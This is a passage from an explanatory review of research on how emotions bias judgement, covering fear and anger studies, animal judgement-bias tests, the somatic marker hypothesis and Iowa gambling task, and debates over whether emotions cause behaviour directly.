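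The theory predicts that an emotion will affect a judgement most when the emotion's appraisals are relevant to it. Risk is a good test because earlier research had found that people worry most about dangers that seem unknown or beyond their control, and fear and anger differ most clearly on these two dimensions. If the theory is right, fear should make people see more risk and anger should make them see less. If only valence matters, both should make people more pessimistic.

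In their first test, Lerner and Keltner measured how prone people were to fear and anger. Fearful people judged future events pessimistically, and angry people judged them optimistically. This is weak evidence that the emotions cause the judgements, because the two groups may differ in many other ways.

*Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) included an experiment that made people frightened or angry. The two groups differed in their estimates of risk. The difference extended to choices, with fearful people avoiding risks and angry people seeking them. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. This result is hard to explain by valence, meaning whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, because anger is unpleasant and happiness is pleasant.

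People's sense of certainty and control helped explain the differences. Anger made people feel more in control, and people who felt more in control were more optimistic. This fits the theory, but Lerner and Keltner changed the emotion, not the sense of control. People reported both control and risk in the same session, so optimism might have made them feel in control.

Other experiments found effects specific to particular emotions. *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (DeSteno, Petty and colleagues, 2000) reports four studies of how likely people thought various events were. Sad people raised their estimates mainly for sad events, and angry people raised theirs mainly for events that would make them angry. This pattern differs from the general increase Johnson and Tversky found, and from the appraisal-tendency account, which concerns certainty and control more than whether an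 event matches the mood. The theories can all be partly right, but together they allow anger to raise some estimates of bad events and lower others, so a researcher has to specify beforehand which events belong in each group.

### Retests of fear and anger

Jennifer Lerner and colleagues (2003) repeated the experiment with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans within about two months of the September 11th attacks in 2001. Fear raised estimates of risk and anger lowered them. The estimates covered terrorism and ordinary dangers such as catching flu. The sample was much larger than in most experiments of the period, but Lerner had helped develop the theory.

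The evidence for fear has held up reasonably well since then. Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The Influence of Fear on Risk Taking*, combined 136 effects from 68 samples and 9,544 participants. Fear was associated with less risk-taking and higher estimates of risk, with an average correlation of 0.22, equivalent to a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. The effect was larger in people with clinical anxiety and when the outcomes were tangible, such as money. It also varied a lot between studies, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Many of the studies measured fear that people already had, so the average doesn't estimate the effect of making someone afraid.

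The evidence on anger is mixed. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) cites an experiment by Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez in which angry people took more risks than frightened people in a gambling task with real stakes. In the same research, angry people took fewer risks than frightened people when the risk came from another player's decision instead of a lottery. This makes sense if angry people expect others to let them down, but it means that anger doesn't simply reduce the weight people give to danger. The 2017 paper itself reports that anger increased risk-taking in men but not in women.

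*Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments* repeats the 2001 research as a Registered Report, in which researchers submit their hypotheses and methods for review before they collect the data. It includes a more precise test that uses each person's full score. The original research divided people into high and low groups, which treats someone just above the dividing line the same as the most fearful person in the sample.

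It also adds hope, which is pleasant but uncertain. For events whose controllability is ambiguous, the appraisal theory predicts that hopeful people will be *less* optimistic about risk, because hope makes the future seem uncertain. A valence-based account predicts that they will be more optimistic. For events that are clearly controllable or clearly not, people have less room for interpretation. The report predicts that judgments of these events will follow valence, with hope and happiness linked to optimism, and fear and anger to pessimism.

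Of these effects, the influence of weather on life satisfaction shrank the most, from about one standard deviation to almost nothing. The influence of mood on life satisfaction also became much smaller. Fear still has a moderate association with caution, and the effect of anger depends on who is angry and where the risk comes from. Fear and anger bias evaluation by changing the estimates that go into a score, but their effects are not large enough to suggest that they usually determine the result.

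### Ambiguous cues in rats and bees

In *Cognitive Bias and Affective State* (2004), Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl described a test that needs no language and so can be used with animals. They taught rats that pressing a lever when one tone played would bring food, and that pressing it when a tone of a different pitch played would bring a burst of unpleasant noise. The rats learned not to press the lever when they heard the second tone. They then kept some of the rats in stable housing and subjected the others to small, unpredictable disruptions, a treatment that produces depression-like signs in rats.

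In the test, the rats heard tones between the two they had learned. A rat that pressed the lever was treating the ambiguous tone as a sign of a good outcome, and one that held back was treating it as a sign of a bad one. The rats from the unpredictable housing were slower to press, and tended to press less often, in response to the food tone and the ambiguous tones closest to it. Researchers call this kind of shift a *judgement bias* and describe the responses as "optimistic" or "pessimistic" without necessarily claiming that the animal feels anything.

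Melissa Bateson and colleagues (2011), in *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, adapted the test for insects. They taught honeybees that one mixture of two smells came with sugar and another with bitter quinine. Bees extend their mouthparts when they expect sugar. The experimenters shook half of the bees for a minute, to imitate an attack on the hive, and then tested all of them with mixtures in between the two they had learned. The shaken bees were less likely than the others to extend their mouthparts to the quinine smell and to the ambiguous smell most like it. They also had lower levels of dopamine, serotonin and octopamine, three chemicals that carry signals in the nervous system.

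### Three reasons to hold back

A rat that doesn't press the lever may have changed how it interprets the tone, but there are other possible explanations. Suppose food is worth 6 to the rat, the noise is worth −4, not pressing is worth 0, and an ambiguous tone seems equally likely to mean food or noise. The rat should press if the expected value of pressing is above 0.

| Change in the stressed rat | Value of pressing | Response |
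| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 | Press |
| Food seems less likely, at 35% | 0.35 × 6 − 0.65 × 4 = −0.5 | Hold back |
| Noise counts double | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 = −1 | Hold back |
| Pressing takes 1.5 units of effort | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 − 1.5 = −0.5 | Hold back |

The stressed rat does the same thing in the last three rows, but its probabilities have changed in one, its payoffs in another, and its willingness to move in the last. The first two are changes in evaluation. The third could be as well, if the rat weighs the effort when it compares its options. But stress might also suppress the rat's movement directly, without any comparison, which would fit the direct-causation view better.

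The clear cues provide a partial check. If the rat is certain that the tone means food, pressing is worth 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 even with the extra effort, so a tired rat should still press but may do it more slowly. Harding's stressed rats responded more slowly to both the food tone and the ambiguous ones, so lower activity or less interest in food could explain part of the result. Bateson's shaken bees responded less to the quinine smell, but their response to the sugar smell did not fall. General sluggishness is therefore a poor explanation, though shaking could have made the bees better at telling the smells apart.

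A better solution is to require an action for both answers. Olga Procenko, Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda (2024), in *Physically Stressed Bees Expect Less Reward in an Active Choice Judgement Bias Test*, trained bumblebees to go to one chamber for a high reward when they saw one colour, and to a different chamber for a low reward when they saw another. When shown colours in between, bees that had been through a simulated attack were less likely to choose the high-reward chamber. Sluggishness would not explain this, because a sluggish bee would be slow to reach either chamber but would have no reason to prefer the low reward.

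The design also rules out some changes in payoffs as explanations. There is no punishment, so the result can't come from giving punishment more weight. And if stress halved the value of all sugar, it would halve both sides of the comparison and leave the choice unchanged.

It is harder to rule out a change in how much better the high reward seems. Suppose a bee believes before it sees the colour that a high reward has probability $\pi$, and let $H$ and $S$ be the values of the high and low rewards. In the standard model, the bee chooses the high-reward chamber if

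$$\frac{P(\text{colour}\mid\text{high})}{P(\text{colour}\mid\text{low})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{S}{H}$$

The left side measures how strongly the colour indicates a high reward. The right side is how much evidence the bee requires. If $\pi$ is 0.5 and the high reward is worth three times as much as the low one, the right side is 1/3. Lowering $\pi$ to 0.4 raises it to 1/2, and so does keeping $\pi$ at 0.5 and making the high reward worth twice as much as the low one. The bee would make the same choices in both cases.

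In Procenko and colleagues' model, the stressed bees chose as they did because they estimated a lower probability of high rewards. To distinguish this from a change in how much the bees valued the rewards, an experimenter needs other evidence of how much the animal wants each one, such as how eagerly it drinks each solution when it already knows which one it has. The experimenter can also change one of the rewards between sessions and check whether stressed and unstressed animals adjust by the same proportion. Models that use response times, like the ones fitted to rats on anxiety-inducing drugs, can help distinguish slow movement from a need for more evidence before responding.

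In the research on fear and anger, people mostly estimated how likely events were rather than how bad they would be. Those experiments are therefore better evidence that an emotion changes predictions, while the animal tests are better evidence that a change in state affects behaviour.

### How large the animal effects are

In *Optimism, Pessimism and Judgement Bias in Animals* (2020), Malgorzata Lagisz and colleagues combined 459 effects from 71 studies of 22 species. All the studies changed the animals' state without drugs, for instance through better or worse housing. Animals in better conditions gave more optimistic responses, as the test's designers had expected, but the overall effect was small.

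The effect was larger when the analysis left out the cues on which the animals had been trained. Leaving them out makes sense, because an animal that knows exactly what a cue means has little room for optimism. The effect was also larger when the researchers used only the cue on which the groups differed most in each study, but this figure is less informative because selecting the biggest differences exaggerates the typical difference. The size of the effect seemed to depend on the animals' sex, the rewards and punishments used in training, and the type of task, including whether the animals made an active choice or held back.

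In *Pharmacological Manipulations of Judgement Bias* (2020), Vikki Neville and colleagues combined 557 effects from 20 articles on how drugs that change people's moods affect animals' responses to ambiguous cues. The drugs generally shifted responses in the direction that their effects on people would suggest, but the results varied with the drug, the dose and the cue. Side effects may explain some of this variation, since a drug that makes a rat drowsy or reduces its appetite will also change how often it presses a lever.

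## 1991 to 2006: somatic markers and the Iowa gambling task

Antonio Damasio, a neurologist at the University of Iowa, studied feelings that people learn to connect with particular options, whereas most of the experiments on mood changed how people felt for reasons unrelated to the options they were judging. In 1991, he and his colleagues proposed the *somatic marker hypothesis* ("somatic" means "of the body"), according to which such a feeling returns when a person considers the option again and helps her judge it before she has finished reasoning about it.

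The idea came from patients with damage to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, describe a patient known as EVR, who lost this area on both sides after a brain tumour. He scored normally or better on laboratory tests of reasoning, memory and attention, and he still knew how people are supposed to behave. But he could no longer plan ahead and tended to choose unsuitable friends and business partners.

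Patients like EVR also showed little emotion. Damasio's team measured their skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, while they looked at neutral pictures and at disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies. Healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain responded to the disturbing pictures, but the patients with ventromedial damage did not. A loud noise or a deep breath still raised these patients' skin conductance normally, so their bodies could produce the response, but the meaning of a picture no longer triggered it.

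The patients in this experiment were all chosen because they had the damage and also made bad decisions, so the experiment can't show whether someone with the same damage but good judgement would have responded to the pictures.

### How a marker forms and returns

*The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes a process that can be divided into four steps.

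1. A person chooses an option, and the outcome produces an emotional state in her body.
2. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that kind of bodily state. It stores only the link, and other parts of the brain hold the facts.
3. When a similar situation comes up, she remembers the relevant facts, and at almost the same time the link brings back something like the original bodily state.
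4. The state accompanies her thought of what the option would lead to, and marks that outcome as good or bad.

Someone who once lost her savings to a charming business partner might feel her stomach tighten when another charming man offers her a deal. She could also work out that the deal is risky, but the feeling comes first.

The bodily state can return by two routes. In the *body loop*, the body changes and the brain registers the change. In the *as-if body loop*, the brain areas that represent the body take on the pattern they would have if the body had changed, but the body isn't involved. Damasio thought that the body loop came first in evolution and that people may now use the as-if loop more often. People may not notice the result of either loop, so a marker doesn't have to be a felt emotion.

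### A score or a filter

A marker could simply be an extra term in an option's score:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i(c) + m(c)$$

Here $m(c)$ is the marker the agent has learned for candidate $c$. If a hawk once attacked the foraging animal in the open field, the memory could lower the field's score as fear's fixed penalty did, even when the animal is calm. Because a marker belongs to one option, it can change which option scores highest, whereas a passing mood affects every option about equally.

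Damasio also proposed that markers let a person quickly reject or accept some options, so that she only has to reason about the rest. This is close to Evans's search hypothesis, but adds that past experience determines which options to rule out.

The two jobs can lead to different choices. Enough extra food in the field would outweigh a negative marker and bring the animal out, but not if the marker had already removed the field from the animal's list of options.

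Only the first job is strictly an evaluation bias. Damasio also thought markers could suppress a learned response without deliberation and incline a person to approach or withdraw, which are closer to the direct-causation view. He thought they strengthen attention and working memory too. The hypothesis is therefore broader than the claim that emotions change scores, and evidence for it isn't necessarily evidence for that claim.

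Damasio argued that without markers, all the options look about equally good, and the person has to rely on logic alone. She will decide slowly and often badly, or give up and choose on impulse.

### Four decks of cards

EVR's problems were obvious in daily life but didn't show up in standard tests. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues designed a card game, now known as the *Iowa gambling task*, to reproduce these problems in the laboratory. The player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks, one card at a time, trying to win as much as possible. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know this in advance.

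| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

In 1994 the team compared 44 healthy people with six patients who had ventromedial damage. The healthy players tried all the decks and gradually settled on C and D by about halfway through. The patients kept playing mostly from A and B until they had lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

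The team then measured skin conductance during the game. After some experience with the decks, healthy players began to sweat slightly in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and this response grew as the game went on. The patients never developed this early response, although they did respond when they lost money. Damasio interpreted the early response as an alarm that marks the bad decks. He recognised that players might instead work out which decks are bad and then react to that knowledge, but he found this less plausible, partly because the response seemed to begin before players could say anything about the decks.

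### Choosing well before knowing why

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) tested whether the response came first. Ten healthy people and six patients played the game. After the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, the experimenters stopped them and asked them to say all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. The experimenters used the answers to divide the game into four stages. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) gives the average card at which healthy players entered each later stage.

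| Stage | Begins at about | What healthy players could say | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-punishment | Card 1 | Nothing, as they had not yet lost money | Tried the decks |
| Pre-hunch | Card 10 | They had no idea what was going on | Began to sweat before taking bad cards and to prefer the good decks |
| Hunch | Card 50 | They suspected that some decks were worse | Preferred the good decks more strongly |
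| Conceptual | Card 80 | They knew which decks were good and bad | Kept to the good decks |

About 30% of the healthy players never reached the last stage but chose well anyway. Half of the patients reached it but still chose badly, and they did not sweat beforehand. The team concluded that an unconscious bias guides people before they have conscious knowledge, and that without this bias, knowledge may not be enough for them to choose well.

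The pattern is striking, but 30% of the healthy group and half of the patient group are only three people each. The evidence that players made good choices before they had a hunch is even weaker, because the results for that stage were not statistically significant.

### Better questions

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players had known more than they said. Someone who thinks that deck B is probably bad might not mention it when a stranger asks an open question about the game. Maia and McClelland had 20 students play with the original questions and another 20 play with a detailed questionnaire. It asked the second group to rate every deck, to name the one they would choose if they had to stick to it, and to estimate its wins and losses. From these estimates, the experimenters calculated what each player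 should expect from a card:

$$\text{expected result} = \text{win} - \frac{\text{losses in ten cards}}{10}\times\text{average loss}$$

A player who understood deck A would answer that each card pays $100, that five cards in ten also carry a loss, and that the average loss is $250. Her expected result is 100 − 0.5 × 250 = −$25 per card, which is reason enough to avoid the deck.

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. The Iowa team had counted any card from A or B as a bad one, but these decks do better than the others early in the game. On one of them, the first penalty comes after nine wins in a row, which leave the player $900 ahead with no reason to stop. Maia and McClelland therefore counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had given that player the best average result so far.

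At every check and on every measure, most players could identify one of their two best decks, and they did so more reliably than they chose those decks. Nearly everyone who chose well could give figures that justified the choice. One player chose well at three of the checks although her figures favored other decks, but she gave a good enough reason when she described the decks.

The detailed questions could have taught players about the game, but the two groups chose cards similarly overall. The group that answered the original questions also reproduced the Iowa team's statistically significant results. The difference therefore seems to come from the questions.

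The experiment doesn't show that players *used* what they knew. A player asked to estimate an average loss may work it out on the spot from the cards she remembers. Maia and McClelland accept this, and they don't rule out unconscious biases. They claim only that how healthy people play the game can be explained without such biases.

In 2005 Bechara and colleagues replied that the hypothesis had never depended on people being unaware of the facts. In their view, an emotional signal assists the decision, and the person may be conscious of the signal, the facts, both or neither. Damasio's 1996 paper supports them on this point, since it allowed for conscious markers. But the Iowa team had also presented sweating that came before any hunch as evidence of unconscious signals, and Dunn and colleagues regard the reply as a retreat that makes the hypothesis hard to tell apart from other accounts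 of decision-making.

The Iowa team also argued that the sweating started too early to result from knowledge. In their rejoinder, Maia and McClelland (2005) reanalysed their own data and found that at least 80% of their players knew by card 50 that the $50 decks were better. They added that there was no statistically significant evidence in the 1997 experiment of stronger responses to the bad decks before that point. Comparing players in two laboratories is a rough way to settle the timing, but the early responses are too uncertain to establish that the sweating came before the knowledge.

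### What the sweating measures

The bad decks have more variable results than the good ones, as well as a lower average. Deck B pays a net $100 on nine cards out of ten and loses a net $1,150 on the other, so its results have a standard deviation of $375, compared with $75 for deck D. A player might sweat before taking a card from deck B because a lot of money is at stake, even if she doesn't know whether the deck is good or bad on average.

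Tomb and colleagues tested this in 2002 by changing the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before choosing from the good decks than from the bad ones. Damasio and his colleagues answered that markers can also be positive, and that in the new game the response might encourage a choice instead of warning against it. That is possible, but if the same rise in sweating can mark a deck as either good or bad, the player needs some other signal to tell which, and the Iowa team had not identified one.

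People may also be able to learn the game without sweating before a choice. Crone and colleagues gave a modified version to 96 students and divided them into three groups by how well they played. Only the best players sweated more before choosing from the bad decks than from the good ones, but the middle group also learned to choose well. A defender of the somatic marker hypothesis could say that the middle group's markers took another bodily form, such as tension in the face, which the experimenters didn't measure.

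About one in five healthy adults does badly at the game, and some of them sweat before bad cards just as good players do. After seeing their results, the Iowa team described these people as risk-takers who overrode their markers. This kind of explanation may be true, but accepting it means that neither good play without the sweat response nor bad play with it counts against the hypothesis.

Even when sweating accompanies good choices, it could result from a decision the player has already made. In an experiment with monkeys playing a simpler version of the game, skin conductance rose after the animal had chosen, in anticipation of the reward. Skin conductance changes slowly, so in people it is difficult to separate the response before a choice from the response between the choice and its result.

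### Marking or reversal?

The patients' losses need an explanation even if healthy players don't rely on markers. The Iowa team proposed "myopia for the future", meaning that the patients are drawn to the immediate $100 and disregard the later penalty. The patients also did badly when the team reversed the game so that the good decks had large immediate penalties and even larger later rewards, so caring too much about reward or too little about punishment can't by itself explain their losses. But Maia and McClelland point out that in the original game the penalty comes on the same card as the gain. Someone who thinks only about the next card still has a reason to prefer C and D.

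They suggest that the patients have trouble with *reversal learning*, which means changing a response once it is no longer rewarded. Decks A and B look best at first, so a player must first learn to prefer them and then to avoid them. In an earlier experiment by Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage in this part of the brain learned to touch one pattern on a screen for points and not to touch another. When the experimenters swapped the patterns' roles, the patients could say that the rules had changed, but they kept responding as before.

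Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested the two explanations against each other by reordering the cards so that decks A and B no longer had an early advantage. If the patients lacked markers, they should still have done badly, because nothing would warn them away from the bad decks. But they did about as well as healthy players. This is the strongest single result against the Iowa team's interpretation of the game, because the reordered decks had the same cards and the same long-run results as the originals.

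Bechara and colleagues replied that reversal itself needs a signal to stop, and that a somatic marker could be that signal. They also noted that the patients, like healthy people, leave a bad deck after a loss, but go back to it sooner and more often. There is also some evidence that the game involves more than reversal. In one experiment, people with schizophrenia learned the original game normally, but chose no better than chance once the experimenters changed which decks were good.

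If markers are only stop signals, though, they do much less than Damasio proposed. The patients in the reordered game learned which decks to prefer, so they could still attach a good or bad value to an option.

### Removing the body's feedback

The most direct way to test whether markers come from the body is to study people whose brains receive less information from it. Dunn and colleagues review several such experiments.

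- Six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that prevents bodily responses such as sweating and changes in heart rate, chose *better* than healthy players.
- People whose spinal cords had been cut at the neck did as well as healthy players.
- Twenty people with nerve damage that reduces feedback from the body did slightly worse, but this result had appeared only in conference abstracts.

Each negative result has an explanation. The people with autonomic failure could still feel their muscles, and a cut spinal cord doesn't block hormones or signals from the face. Participants in any of these studies could also have been using the as-if loop. This last explanation is weaker for autonomic failure, because people who have had the disease for a long time also lose tissue in brain areas that represent the state of the body. Dunn and colleagues object that no experiment could block every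 bodily route and the as-if loop at once, which makes the hypothesis almost impossible to disprove.

The evidence supports some parts of the hypothesis much better than others. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can ruin a person's decisions while leaving her intelligence intact, and experiments outside Iowa have usually also found that people sweat before choosing bad cards. Dunn and colleagues also find reasonable support for the network of brain areas that Damasio proposed. But these experiments don't show that sweating, or any other change in the body, causes people to choose well. In *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, Linquist and Bartol distinguish emotion's role in decisions, which the research on patients suggests, from the somatic marker hypothesis, which they describe as a possible account of the mechanism behind that role.

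A weaker version of the somatic marker hypothesis is easier to defend. Players may learn to think of a deck as "bad" without understanding its wins and losses, and this label may guide their choices. Dunn and colleagues consider this possibility consistent with the broad claim that emotion guides decisions. The label would bias how players evaluate their choices, but it wouldn't necessarily improve their decisions. In an investment task, patients with ventromedial damage did better than healthy people, whose decisions were more affected by previous wins and losses.

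### Does a marker need a body?

Damasio's as-if loop allows a marker to work without any change in the body, as long as the brain represents such a change. Edmund Rolls went further and argued that sending a signal to the body and reading it back would be a slow and noisy way to choose an action. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects directly to the *striatum*, a deeper brain area that helps select actions, and damage to the part of the striatum that receives these connections also impairs reversal learning. Maia and McClelland therefore think it likely that the same region makes people sweat through one set of connections and guides their choices through another. Injuries usually destroy both sets, so patients would lose both the sweating and the guidance even if neither loss caused the other.

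For designers of artificial agents this is a practical question, since most programs have no body to consult. A program could store one number for each deck and adjust it after every card:

$$m \leftarrow m + \alpha\,(\text{result} - m)$$

The marker $m$ starts at zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much the latest card counts. If the program takes ten cards from deck B, with nine wins of $100 followed by a net loss of $1,150, the result depends on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 0.1, the marker climbs to about 61, falls to −60, and needs five more wins to become positive again. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the marker falls much further, to −525, but needs only three wins to recover. A program that gives this much weight to the latest card will avoid deck B after a loss but return to it too soon. The patients do something similar, and fitting a model to their choices suggested that the most recent result influences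 them more than the deck's whole history.

The stored number marks an option as good or bad based on past experience, so the program doesn't have to recall every card. It does the first job Damasio gave markers, and with a cut-off it could do the second. A bodily state would also affect attention, memory and readiness to act all at once, which a number attached to one deck doesn't do unless the designer connects it to those processes. Some later agents store such tags with their memories. Whether such a tag should be called emotional depends on how much else in the agent it changes.

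## 2000 to 2016: the dispute over whether emotions cause behaviour directly

In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) define emotions by how broadly they affect an agent. An emotion may change almost everything the agent is doing, whereas a number attached to one deck of cards changes only one score. Cosmides and Tooby assume that natural selection has given the mind many specialised programs, for example for finding food, recognising faces, sleeping and watching for predators. These programs can interfere with each other. An animal can't sleep and run from a lion at the same time, so something has to switch off sleep when the lion appears. Cosmides and Tooby propose that emotions do this. They describe an emotion as a higher-level program that detects a kind of situation our ancestors often faced and switches other programs on or off or changes their settings.

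Their main example is the fear of being stalked at night. A frightened person hears creaks and rustles that she would normally ignore, and she needs less evidence before she treats one as a footstep. This makes her more likely to catch a real threat, but also gives her more false alarms. Safety matters more to her, and she stops feeling hungry. She now sees a closet or the branches of a tree as hiding places. If there is a lion, she infers from where it is looking whether it has seen her, which may determine whether she freezes or bolts.

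This fear affects every step from situation to action. It adds candidate actions, changes predictions and how much safety counts, and sometimes triggers a response that the person experiences as involuntary. The theory therefore includes the evaluation-bias view but also allows emotions to cause behaviour directly. The person doesn't have to feel afraid, because Cosmides and Tooby think people can be in an emotional state without being aware of it.

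The theory is hard to test as a whole. The experiments on fear and risk support one of the changes on the list, but they don't show that a single program makes all of them.

### Anger and the weight on someone else's welfare

Some of the settings that an emotion adjusts are *internal regulatory variables*, quantities the mind stores and uses to weigh options. Cosmides and Tooby's examples include self-esteem, the relative value of different goals, and an estimate of how formidable one is compared with someone else. These variables became a main topic of *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions* (Tooby and Cosmides, 2008).

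Tooby and Cosmides later developed an account of anger with Aaron Sell, in which the important variable is the weight one person gives to another's welfare. Suppose Tom can take a shortcut at work that saves him 4 hours but costs Ann 10. If he gives her welfare a weight of $w$ relative to his own, the shortcut scores

$$4 - 10w$$

With $w$ at 0.3, the score is 1 and Tom takes the shortcut. Ann finds out and gets angry. On this account, the function of her anger is to make him raise $w$, through a threat either to harm him or to stop helping him. If $w$ rises to 0.5, the same shortcut scores −1 and he no longer takes it.

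Ann can pursue this aim by arguing, shouting or refusing to cover his next shift, so her anger doesn't determine exactly what she does. Her anger is also unusual among the examples so far because the weight it is meant to change belongs to another agent.

### Baumeister's case against direct causation

In *How Emotion Shapes Behavior*, Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007) also assumed that emotions must have helped our ancestors, but denied that the main function of a conscious emotion is to cause behaviour. They had once taken direct causation for granted, but began to doubt it when they noticed how often emotions led to no behaviour.

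People watching a film may feel fear, grief and joy without leaving their seats. People often get angry without becoming aggressive, and they are sometimes aggressive without being angry. Frightened rabbits often freeze instead of fleeing, and frightened soldiers sometimes walk towards the people shooting at them. Even when an emotion does lead to action, it doesn't specify which action. Schwarz and Clore pointed out that you can't tell from someone's fear whether she will sell her shares, listen to the weather report or start running.

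The film example damages the evaluation-bias view less than the direct-causation view. Leaving the cinema wouldn't make the viewer safer, so she has no reason to leave, however much weight fear makes her give to danger. Someone who thinks fear directly causes flight has to add that something else stops her.

Baumeister and colleagues also argued that much of the evidence that seems to show emotions directly causing behaviour is misleading, because people who act on a bad mood are often trying to get rid of it. Their experiments supporting this claim are the strongest part of their case.

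Their remaining argument is that acting directly on an emotion often turns out badly. In experiments by Leith and Baumeister, upset people preferred gambles with a large but unlikely payoff, even when the chance of a bad outcome was as high as 98%. Baumeister and colleagues reasoned that if emotions existed mainly to cause behaviour like this, natural selection would have favoured people with fewer emotions.

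This argument is weaker because natural selection depends on average results in past environments. Tooby and Cosmides describe an emotion as a bet: the response that worked best on average for our ancestors in a certain kind of situation. Their example is a jealous attack on a rival, which may often have succeeded before there were police and prisons. A response that works best on average can still fail in many cases, and experimenters who look for irrational behaviour will mostly find the failures.

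Leith and Baumeister's results also suggest that emotion changed how people evaluated the gambles. In one study, angry people stopped making the bad choices when the experimenters had them spend half a minute listing the pros and cons of each option.

### Too slow for the tiger

Baumeister and colleagues separate two things that people call emotion. *Automatic affect* is a quick sense that something is good or bad, and *conscious emotion* is a full state such as fear or guilt.

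| | Automatic affect | Conscious emotion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | A fraction of a second | Seconds or minutes |
| Awareness | Sometimes | Always |
| Bodily arousal | Little or none | Usually |
| How many at once | Several, which may conflict | One, which may be a blend |
| Main role in the theory | Steering current behaviour | Prompting reflection and learning |

Baumeister and colleagues use this distinction to question the favourite example of direct causation, in which fear saves someone from a predator. If an early human needed conscious fear to make her run from a tiger, she would first have to recognise the tiger, judge the danger, become physically aroused and recognise this arousal as fear. They estimate that this would take at least several seconds and more likely minutes, by which time the tiger might have caught her. Automatic affect takes about a tenth of a second, so she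 could already be running before she feels afraid.

On this account, conscious fear is still useful. The arousal may help her run faster and for longer. Afterwards, she may remember the fear when she thinks of the meadow where she met the tiger, and feel uneasy about going back.

The timing argument assumes that fear is the conscious feeling. By Cosmides and Tooby's definition, fear begins when the woman's mind detects the tiger and changes its settings, and the feeling may come later or not at all. Fear in this sense could have started her running, so the argument shows at most that *felt* fear comes too late to do so. It leaves open whether the faster process directly makes her flee or biases a very quick comparison of her options. It also doesn't apply to slow dangers, and Baumeister and colleagues accept that fear can build up and influence behaviour during a long emergency.

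### Feedback, reflection and anticipation

If conscious emotions don't usually cause the behaviour that accompanies them, their use needs another explanation. Baumeister and colleagues propose that emotions affect behaviour indirectly, and use guilt as an example.

1. Someone does something that hurts a friend, and feels guilty. The guilt is *feedback* that the action turned out badly.
2. The guilt makes her think about what she did and what she could have done instead. This *reflection* may lead her to revise the rule she was following, such as "if a joke occurs to me, I tell it".
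3. When a similar situation arises, a slight twinge of guilt warns her that she will feel bad if she does it again. This *anticipation* leads her to choose something else.

The twinge is automatic affect, and Baumeister and colleagues equate the trace behind it with Damasio's somatic marker. In terms of the scoring formula, an emotion felt now changes the later scores of options. Their theory therefore replaces direct causation with a delayed evaluation bias, though it also says emotions change which rules a person follows. It doesn't require markers to be bodily, so most objections to the Iowa team's account of sweating don't affect it.

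Several findings fit the theory. Wood, Quinn and Kashy found that people feel stronger emotions when doing something new than when following a habit, as one would expect if emotions help people learn. Simon's interrupt theory makes a similar prediction, so this finding isn't evidence for one over the other. In a study by Schachter and Latané, students who had unknowingly taken a tranquilliser cheated more on a test. This may be because they didn't expect to feel guilty, but the drug could also have made them less afraid of getting caught.

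People can also learn the wrong lesson from reflection. Ratner and Herbst had people choose between a stockbroker whose decisions succeeded 54% of the time and one whose decisions succeeded 43% of the time. Most chose the better broker. When they learned that his decision had failed, most switched to the worse one, and their regret accounted for the switch. One failure is weak evidence against a broker who is expected to fail 46% of the time, so their regret led them to give it too much weight.

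Two studies support anticipation more directly. Richard, van der Pligt and de Vries asked some people how they felt about having unsafe sex and asked others how they would expect to feel afterwards. The second group took fewer sexual risks over the next several months. Bar-Hillel and Neter offered people a small amount of money to swap their lottery ticket for another with the same chance of winning. Fewer than half agreed, compared with 90% of people who could swap one pen for an identical one. The likely reason is that people don't expect to regret swapping a pen, but they know they might regret giving away a winning ticket.

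### What people do when they think their mood can't change

Experiments have repeatedly found that sadness makes people more helpful. This seems to support direct causation, but sad people may help because they expect it to cheer them up. To test this, in 1984 Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini gave some participants a placebo and told them that it would keep their mood the same for about an hour.

Sad people who believed their mood could change helped more than people in a neutral mood, as in earlier experiments. Among those who believed the pill had frozen their mood, the sad people helped the least. If sadness simply triggered helping, the pill should have made no difference.

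Later experiments applied the same idea to other behaviours. Tice, Bratslavsky and Baumeister found that sad people ate more cookies, but not if the experimenters had told them that eating wouldn't improve their mood. Upset people also stopped preferring a smaller, immediate reward when they thought their mood couldn't change. They put off work only if their mood seemed changeable and the alternative was fun. Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips found that an insult made people more aggressive, but not after they had taken a pill that supposedly froze their mood.

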